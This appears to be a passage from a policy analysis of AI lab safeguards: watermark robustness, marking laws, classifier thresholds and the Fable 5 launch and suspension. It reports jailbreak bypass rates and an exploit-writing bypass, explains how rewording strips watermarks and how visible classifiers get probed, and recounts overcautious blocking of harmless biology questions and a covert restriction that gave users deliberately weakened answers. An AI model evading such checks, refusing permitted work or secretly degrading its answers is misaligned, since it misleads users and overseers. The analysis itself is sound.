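This benign result doesn't carry over to a visibly weak safeguard. The firms in the model head off the law by actually polluting less. They commit to their voluntary cuts, and consumers know how large the cuts are. A lab that hopes to head off a law with an easily removed watermark is offering much less than it appears to, and officials will accept the watermark only if they don't check how well it works.

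### What happened when nobody checked the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried voluntary regulation with almost no outside checking. By the late 1980s it had a terrible reputation, mainly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a program it required every member to adopt. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public and the government distrust or think inherently unsafe.

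Responsible Care covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. King and Lenox examined the program about ten years later in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. At that point, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's chemical releases by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the program began.

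The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the one about membership. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. Still, the data show no sign that the program made its members improve faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over these years, and non-members improved faster after 1990, possibly because critics turned to them.

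The program's appeal to dirty firms shows a weakness in the simple signaling example, which assumed that being believed is worth the same to everyone. Polluters had more to gain from looking responsible because they had more to fear from regulators, lawsuits and campaigners. If being believed is worth 16 to a careless lab instead of 10, the lab will adopt even a strong safeguard that costs it 14, and the safeguard will no longer distinguish it from a careful lab. A low-cost measure is an even less reliable signal, because the companies most eager to adopt it may be those with the most to hide.

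King and Lenox describe such a program as a potential "smoke screen". Without the program, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way and outsiders could learn something from the differences, but a common code makes the companies look alike. King and Lenox propose sanctions by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out how each firm is performing. They contrast the chemical program with the nuclear industry's, which was backed by a federal regulator and, by one detailed account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

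Outsiders such as AISI and FAR.AI already test safeguards against biological misuse, so a lab has little reason to expect a weak biology filter to impress a government that reads their results. The regulatory-signaling explanation is more believable for measures that officials know only from a company's description. Even for those measures, the chemical study shows that a weak program can attract poor performers, but not that it kept a law from passing.

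### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and developing watermarks. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance, and breaking a commitment carried no penalty. The government started the initiative, however, so signing was not simply a tactic the companies had devised to avoid a law.

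To check what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues later divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disputes. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

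Two results show the difference between signals that are easy to send and those that are harder to send. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership therefore doesn't help an observer distinguish between them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. These agreements are more informative because a company with something to hide would be less comfortable with them, though the institute may also have been more interested in the leading labs.

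At first sight, the scores also support the regulatory-signaling explanation. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and provenance, which outsiders can see, but 17% on protecting model weights, which they can't. (The paper also gives the second average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) A company that cared mainly about appearances would likewise put more effort into the safeguards outsiders can see.

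But the comparison is much weaker than it looks, mainly because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had published about themselves, and a company has a good security reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Even if every company had worked equally hard on both, watermarking would score higher. Many companies also got full marks on watermarking because they made no audio or image models, though the eight that did still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. The scores also don't measure how easily someone could remove a watermark.

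It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe development, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have worked harder to keep their promises, or they may have promised things they were already doing. Every company kept its promise to report what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies have to describe their products to sell them.

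### When customers pay for safety

Market forces might also explain the safeguards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a lab that has no need to impress regulators because its customers pay for safer models. In Tsoy's example, several travel agencies use the same provider's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

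In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each client firm, and each client may add safety training of its own before competing with the others for customers. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the client's. The parameter b is how expensive accidents are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose training is less useful to a client than training on the client's own data.

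Tsoy finds that competition generally leads clients to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each client wants lower accident costs than its competitors and gains partly at their expense. The provider may spend too little. Its training helps every client, and the clients would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model. But the provider has to bargain over the fee with each client separately, so it recovers only part of the value it creates.

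In this model, a safeguard can be weak without the provider deceiving anyone. The provider stops improving it when further work would cost more than it can recover in fees, and leaves the rest to its clients. Each client has a target level of safety and, up to a point, adds whatever the provider's training lacks. Making the provider share the clients' existing liability for accidents wouldn't change the outcome in this model, because the provider would charge higher fees.

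Tsoy's assumptions limit what his explanation covers. He excludes catastrophic risks, treats all clients as alike, and assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. In practice, a filter that blocks more dangerous requests often blocks more harmless ones too. Most importantly for signaling, he assumes that clients know how safe the product is when they negotiate. If they couldn't tell, they wouldn't pay extra for a safer model, and the provider, like Spence's job applicants, would need a way to prove its quality.

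Client demand also explains only safeguards against harm that falls on the client. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot misinforms a customer, but not when a stranger uses the same provider's model to work on a biological weapon. Client demand alone therefore can't easily explain why biology was the best-protected domain in FAR.AI's tests. If paying customers were the main influence, labs would protect models best against embarrassing mistakes and have little reason to spend heavily on biology.

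## Watermarks and labels: legal duty, commercial cost and easy removal

Customers have even less reason to pay for a watermark. It mostly helps people who later find a text or picture and want to know its source, which some customers would rather keep hidden. Yet by December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all adding hidden marks to at least some of their models' text, and ordinary rewording can erase them.

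### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one of the likely ones at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) shows how to hide a pattern in these random choices.

Before the model picks each token, a program uses the developer's secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into favored tokens and the rest, and slightly raises the scores of the favored ones. The model then picks a token as usual. The split changes each time, so the program may favor a word in one sentence and not in the next, and readers see no pattern. A detector that has the key can reconstruct every split and count the favored tokens.

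Some favored words will turn up by chance in any text, including one that a person wrote. The detector therefore calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is how many of them are favored, and γ is the share that would be favored by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favored words over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the size of a typical random fluctuation.

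Suppose a passage has 200 words and the program favors half the vocabulary at each step (γ = 0.5). Text without a watermark would contain about 100 favored words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. That is above the threshold of 4 that *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses as an example, so the detector reports a watermark. Text without one would pass that threshold about three times in 100,000.

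Suppose someone rewords the passage, replacing 120 of the 200 words. The 80 remaining words include about 52 favored ones, and the 120 new words include about 60 by chance. The total is 112, so z falls to 1.7 and the detector does not flag the passage.

Detection depends on the length of a passage as much as on editing. When 65% of the words are favored, as in this example, a passage needs about 180 words to reach the threshold. After the rewording, only 56% are favored, and a passage would need about 1,100. Rewording therefore weakens a watermark but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Adobe describes follow-up work in which Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that the signal could survive paraphrasing by people and machines, although the detector sometimes needed much more text to detect it with high confidence.

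The calculation also overstates how well the watermark survives editing. Each split depends on the words before it, so replacing one word also disrupts detection for the next few. If the split depends on the previous four words and someone replaces a quarter of the text at random, the chance that a given word and the four before it are all unchanged is about 24% (0.75 to the fifth power).

#### Where the model has no choice

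A model can watermark text only where it could have chosen different words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*. The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark key has no choice to influence. The same is true of much computer code and of text in which the model has only corrected a person's grammar.

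Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that differs slightly from the favored list. The key replaces the source of randomness in the draw, without making any word more common overall. OpenAI's method, textGrain, has a similar aim. Its lead author, the statistician Li Xiang, explained it to Fan (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the odds stay even across all keys. But any single key makes the model's choice less random, and strengthening the signal usually reduces the randomness further. TextGrain lets the developer limit this loss.

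A developer could therefore make the watermark somewhat easier to detect by accepting more predictable text. That would help with short passages and light edits, but the pattern would still be lost wherever someone replaced the words.

### How well it works in practice

OpenAI measured textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 in the formula above. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those 400 tokens long. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics.

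According to Fan, replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

Editing also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which came from a watermarked model. If the detector catches 92% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 92 cheats and nine of the 900 students who wrote their own essays, so about one accusation in 11 is false. If all 100 cheats change a quarter of the words, the detector catches 17 of them and still flags the nine innocent students, so about a third of the accusations are false.

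Even a correct positive doesn't prove to a school that Claude composed a student's essay. Anthropic points out that the mark can't be used to tell an essay Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, because Claude chose every word.

### Pictures and file records

A developer has more room to hide a pattern in a picture, which may contain millions of pixels whose colors can shift slightly without anyone noticing. A pattern spread across the whole image has a good chance of surviving a crop or ordinary compression, but it weakens as people alter the picture, and enough alteration will remove it.

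Provenance metadata is a signed note added to an image file, and it doesn't change the image itself. Most large developers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The signature lets a program check who issued the note and whether anyone has since changed it. A note can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) states that metadata can disappear when people upload or download a file, resize it, convert it to another format or take a screenshot.

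Most people who do these things aren't trying to hide anything, so metadata is usually lost by accident, while a safety classifier generally fails only when someone tries to bypass it. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of where a picture came from.

The two methods partly make up for each other's faults, and OpenAI now puts both on its images. Combining them is harder for text. A metadata record survives any rewording as long as it stays attached to the file, but people usually copy the words without the file.

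### The watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a working text watermark at least two years before it released one. The tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in August 2024. In a survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favored a detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

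OpenAI responded in an updated blog post that the method held up against simple paraphrasing but, as Search Engine Journal reported, was easy to get around by more thorough means, such as having another AI model reword the text. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

These reasons are compatible, and all of them may have been sincere. But when OpenAI launched textGrain in October 2026, it said the watermark was still vulnerable to rewording, so removability alone can't have been enough to stop the company from shipping one. The method had changed, and textGrain may harm a model's writing less than its predecessor would have. The bigger change was that European law now required a mark from both OpenAI and its rivals, so customers who disliked watermarks had fewer alternatives.

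The survey is weaker evidence of commercial cost than critics sometimes suggest. People often keep using a product after saying they would use it less, and the question described a case in which only OpenAI acted. But a company could hesitate without proof that a third of its users would leave, because a safeguard that earned it nothing would not be commercially worth even a modest chance of losing a small share of them.

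### What the laws require

Three large jurisdictions now have marking rules. The important difference for developers is whether a mark must only be present when the output leaves the system or must also be hard to remove.

| Law | Start date | What developers must add | Does the mark have to be hard to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | August 2, 2026; December 2 for systems already on the market | A machine-readable mark in text, images, audio and video | Yes, as far as is technically feasible |
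| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | A hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, but not text | Yes, extremely hard, as far as is technically feasible |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | A record in the file's metadata, and a visible label in many cases | No, but the measures forbid malicious removal |

#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with one another as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. A study for the European Commission (2026) defines robustness partly as a technique's "resilience to editing". A mark that anyone can remove with a few clicks would therefore not comply if a more robust one were practical.

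An amending regulation gave providers four more months, until December 2, to meet the legal duty for systems already on the European market before August 2 (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The Commission also published a code of practice in June 2026 that sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day predicts in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) that the code will become an important reference point for compliance. The European Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. About 190 organizations, including Anthropic,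 had signed by mid-August.

Developers helped to shape this standard. OpenAI was one of hundreds of contributors to the drafting and asked that the code remain "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a news report in which Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the 200-token threshold had been discussed with major providers.

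Such a code would be hard to write without the companies, because they know best what their systems can do. But a duty that depends on the state of the art has the same flaw as judging a developer by its peers, because providers can all comply with fragile marks if none of them invests in sturdier ones.

#### California and China

California's law applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. On paper it has the strictest standard of the three, because the hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool. But the law leaves out text, where removal is hardest to prevent. Amendments passed in 2025 delayed its start from January to August 2026. From January 2027, they also bar large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data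 from what users post, as far as feasible.

China's measures require a metadata record that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A developer can therefore comply with a record that is lost when the file is converted to another format, although anyone who deletes the record maliciously breaks the rules. The measures also require platforms to check uploads for the record and tell users what they find.

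A ban on removing watermarks or labels places no burden on developers and mainly restrains people who care about the rules. A technical standard would place the burden on developers, but both jurisdictions that have one require only what is feasible. None of these laws requires a company to make watermarks survive rewording before it sells a chatbot.

### What the companies do now

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, well before any European duty applied. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google has also released a version of the text watermark that other developers can use.

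Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2, 2026, citing the EU AI Act. It does so worldwide only because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and it said it would keep looking at other approaches. By early November it had begun to mark at least two older models. The French company Mistral published its own method, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, on December 2, the day the grace period ended. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a stricter setting than OpenAI's.

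OpenAI's plan is the most revealing because it varies by place and product. The company said in October that it would start marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU by default within weeks. Elsewhere, text from both products stays unmarked. Businesses that use its models through the API, the interface for software developers, can turn on the watermark in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI said the regional launch gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

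By contrast, the company did not limit its image marking to Europe. It began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. Anyone can check a picture with its public web tool, but only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the text detector.

Technical reasons explain part of this contrast. Image marks survive everyday handling better, and misjudging a student's essay may do more damage than misjudging a picture. But the commercial risks also differ. Many people use ChatGPT to write emails, essays and reports they send under their own names, and they have more reason to object to a hidden mark than someone who makes a cartoon for fun.

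#### Can outsiders confirm the mark?

Because the text detectors are closed, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's claim that its watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm Anthropic's watermark without the key, using a published test in which a model writes a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. If a secret key influences the model's choices, some digits should consistently make particular words more likely.

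Ten initial versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic said the model had one. Desyatirikov then used a small open model to show that this was weak evidence that the watermark was missing. A small choice in how the watermark is programmed could hide it from the test while it still worked in ordinary text.

A redesigned test found that the digits shifted Fable 5.1's choices by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without any watermark had also shown a shift as large as Fable's. The best evidence came after Anthropic started watermarking the two comparison models, when one of them developed a shift of about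 the same size, with no refusals.

Anthropic is probably telling the truth, but a skilled researcher needed thousands of responses and a lucky change in the company's products to reach that conclusion. An ordinary regulator or journalist couldn't do the same. Until someone with the key publishes a test, a lab gets the same credit for a watermark whether or not it works well. OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing figures that make its own product look fragile.

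### Missing marks and lost labels

The leading labs are unusual. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that 38% of 50 widely used image generators had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate labels for deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people, places or events.

The White House signatories that make audio or images scored far higher on watermarking, but those scores were based only on what the companies had published about themselves. The audit covered the wider market, including many services that put their own interface on someone else's model. It also took place before the European duty applied, when leaving out a watermark was usually legal.

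Even a law requiring watermarks is unlikely to achieve full coverage, because anyone running an open-weight model can skip the watermarking step as easily as they can skip a classifier. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the weights instead, but retraining can remove the mark, just as it can remove refusals.

Viewers may never see a mark, even if it was intact when the content left the developer. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video that carried the developer's C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

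Platforms also have commercial reasons not to display labels. In a news analysis that Uuk also summarizes, Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. A platform that earns money from attention therefore stands to lose revenue by displaying a label. A developer can't fix this alone, but it can choose a mark that platforms can read easily.

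### Why ship a mark that rewording removes?

Replacing words weakens every text watermark now in use, so this weakness is little evidence of any developer's motives. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including Google's. Judging by what peers already run, the weakness is unavoidable for now. Choices a company can make freely are better evidence, such as when it starts watermarking, where it does so, and who may use the detector.

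Legal compliance explains the timing well. OpenAI held back one watermark for years, then launched another two months after the legal duty took effect and turned it on by default only where the law applied. Anthropic says it is complying with the law. Compliance is a less flattering motive than concern for the public, but a less cynical one than putting on a show for regulators. The law already exists, so the companies aren't using a voluntary mark to prevent it. At most, they may hope that it won't become stricter.

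Google fits this account less well, because it watermarked Gemini's text when no law required it to. Search and YouTube give it an unusual interest in recognizing machine-made material, and it may also have expected the rules that came later. Its example shows that a large company could watermark text in 2024 and keep competing, which weakens the claim that the commercial risk left OpenAI no choice.

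Labs did have reason to fear losing customers over watermarks. When Anthropic announced its watermark, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* covered a backlash in which one critic predicted that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". The watermark itself has little effect on the product. Anthropic reports no loss of quality in its internal tests and a negligible effect on speed, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it served watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Nearly all the commercial risk comes from how customers feel about having their text marked. A law that binds every competitor reduces that risk, which may be why OpenAI could support the European code after shelving its own tool.

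Outsiders therefore can't treat a watermark as a sign that a lab is careful when the law requires one. A lab would give better evidence of care by also using watermarks where no law requires them and customers may dislike them.

A weak mark may still be worth having because many people never try to remove it. Li told Fan that textGrain's main practical use at present is against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged. That is a sensible goal, and it seems realistic for images, since most people who forward a fake photograph didn't make it and have no reason to tamper with it. A platform that reads the watermark could therefore warn the next viewer.

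A text watermark is useful only if someone can check for it. OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Li adds that an open detector would let people rework a passage until it passed. Both are good reasons, but restricting the detector means the watermark deters little. A student in Paris can submit an unedited ChatGPT essay, and a teacher who isn't on OpenAI's list of approved users can't check it for the watermark.

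## Safety classifiers: where the blocking threshold is set and who pays for it

A safety classifier, like a watermark detector, produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the service blocks a request or an answer. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more people with innocent questions. A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but building one takes research, whereas the developer can move the threshold at any time. The threshold is therefore fairly direct evidence of how the developer weighs missed attacks against blocked innocent questions.

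### When blocking is worth it

Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that a request is harmful. Let B be the cost of refusing a harmless request and H the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is pH. The service should block when allowing would cost more:

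pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If a wrongful refusal causes 10 cents' worth of trouble and a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage on average, the service should refuse any request whose probability of leading to harm is above 0.10/1,000.10, or about one in 10,000. At that threshold, it would refuse many requests that are almost certainly innocent.

A safety classifier can block many harmless requests for each malicious one, because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it flags about 1,000 harmless ones and, if it works, the malicious one. About 99.9% of blocked requests therefore come from innocent users. To reduce this to ten wrongful blocks for each malicious request, the developer would need a false positive rate of 0.01%.

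Blocking all 1,001 requests is still worthwhile if a harmful answer costs more than 1,000 times as much as a wrongful refusal, or more than $100 in this example. But this calculation averages over all the blocked requests, and those with very high scores are much more likely to be malicious than those just above the threshold. A lab that looks only at the average may therefore block many borderline requests for too little benefit.

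If the possible harm is great enough, the same arithmetic favors blocking a whole subject. Suppose a harmful answer about biology did $1 million of damage on average. The threshold for blocking a request would then be a one-in-ten-million chance that it is malicious. An ordinary request has a one-in-100,000 chance, which is 100 times the threshold, so the service should refuse every biology question until its classifier can identify the harmless ones with great confidence.

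The formula gives the best threshold for society, but a lab doesn't bear all of these costs. If it expects to lose only $10 of the $1,000 in damage, perhaps through bad publicity, its threshold is about one in 100. It will allow requests up to 100 times as likely to be harmful as the best threshold for society would allow. But a customer on a monthly plan may lose an hour's work to a wrongful refusal while the lab loses nothing, and a lab that ignores this will block too much. Where an attack could do great damage to strangers, though, allowing too much should be the much larger error, so a lab that considers only its own costs will block too little.

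### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cyber classifier. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system then combines the two results. Two stages help when attackers are rare. For example, if the first stage wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the service would block only 0.1% of harmless requests.

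Anthropic also set the classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls this band the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block them all.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), are daily work for security professionals. Anthropic blocks them because it can't yet tell who has permission.
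- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly serve defense, but the safety margin still catches a large fraction of them.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through.

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the service passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This lowers B in the formula, since an answer from a slightly weaker model is a smaller loss than no answer, and a lower B justifies a lower threshold. Software developers who use the model through the API get only a refusal unless they set up the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves.

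The wide margin made Fable 5 harder to misuse. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker completed 5% of simple offensive tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. 0DIN, which pays researchers for bypasses, reported that 130 bypasses from its catalog worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. AISI needed a few hours to get answers to single malicious questions. After about two more days, its bypass sometimes allowed several steps of an attack but could not reliably extract a complete one. AISI's result was close to Anthropic's forecast that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

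Anthropic chose the wide margin for speed as well as caution. At launch it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It later estimated that a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Using a crude one let Anthropic start selling the model to programmers at once, but it also meant that more people with harmless biology questions were blocked.

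### Who got blocked

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nobody has published the proportion of sessions that are malicious, but if it were one in 100,000, a 5% rate would interrupt about 5,000 sessions for each malicious one. The interruptions were also very unevenly distributed.

A small pseudonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects. The service blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. It blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. There was much better reason to guard virology, yet the service blocked slightly fewer of those questions, 11 of 15. It blocked none of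 the computer security questions.

Fifteen questions per subject is a very small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But if the true blocking rate for high-school biology had been 80%, the chance of seeing all 15 questions blocked would have been less than 4%. The classifier was evidently responding to a question's subject and hardly at all to its danger. Under the formula, blocking by subject is the right choice when the possible harm is enormous and the classifier can't yet tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones.

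Anthropic's own figure for wrongful refusals is much lower. It found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Its test used different questions, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, and ran with the switch to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, turned on. A question that Opus 4.8 answered probably didn't count as a refusal, so a lab can report almost no refusals even when many users don't get the model they chose.

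Independent evaluators had trouble with the same switch. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, one of Anthropic's tools recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Even Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

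### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models and at first hid the restriction from the people it affected, who received deliberately weakened answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original description, which listed altering the user's prompt among the possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic and disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of a 319-page document.

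People who seldom agree began protesting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes open-source developers, safety researchers and former Anthropic staff. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The day after launch, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for biology and cybersecurity.

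Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy involves the same trade-off as the threshold. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account for developers: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Attackers who can see when they have triggered a classifier can adjust their requests until they no longer do, so the developer needs a wide margin to stop them. A hidden classifier can be narrower, so it catches fewer innocent people. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

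But secrecy also makes each false positive much more harmful. A researcher who gets an open refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may build on it or wrongly conclude that an approach doesn't work. The 0.03% figure doesn't measure this harm, or the effect on everyone outside the 0.03% who has to wonder whether a poor answer had been degraded.

The harm this safeguard was meant to prevent is also harder to separate from Anthropic's own interests. The company said it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. That is a genuine safety argument, and Anthropic had raised the risk in a February report. But those developers are also its competitors, so a lab that cared only about market share would have wanted the same restriction. Anthropic kept this category of refusal. Willison welcomed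 the new visibility but would have preferred the company to drop the category entirely.

### The shutdown

Anthropic received the order to suspend Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after launch. The order barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

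Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some believed AISI's partial bypass was the cause, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department had acted on a finding from Amazon. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) also relayed the Journal's account. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

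David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that before the order the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and the company had refused to fix it (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Anthropic replied that the bypass wasn't serious. On June 12 it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every company. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic may well have heard about the bypass, judged it harmless and declined to act.

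Some security professionals sided with Anthropic on the order. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* called the order a "drastic step", and the group helped draft a June 14 open letter asking the government to reconsider. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, pointed to the underlying difficulty that defenders and attackers want the same tools.

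On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are among the uses Anthropic says it wants to allow.

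#### How dangerous was the bypass?

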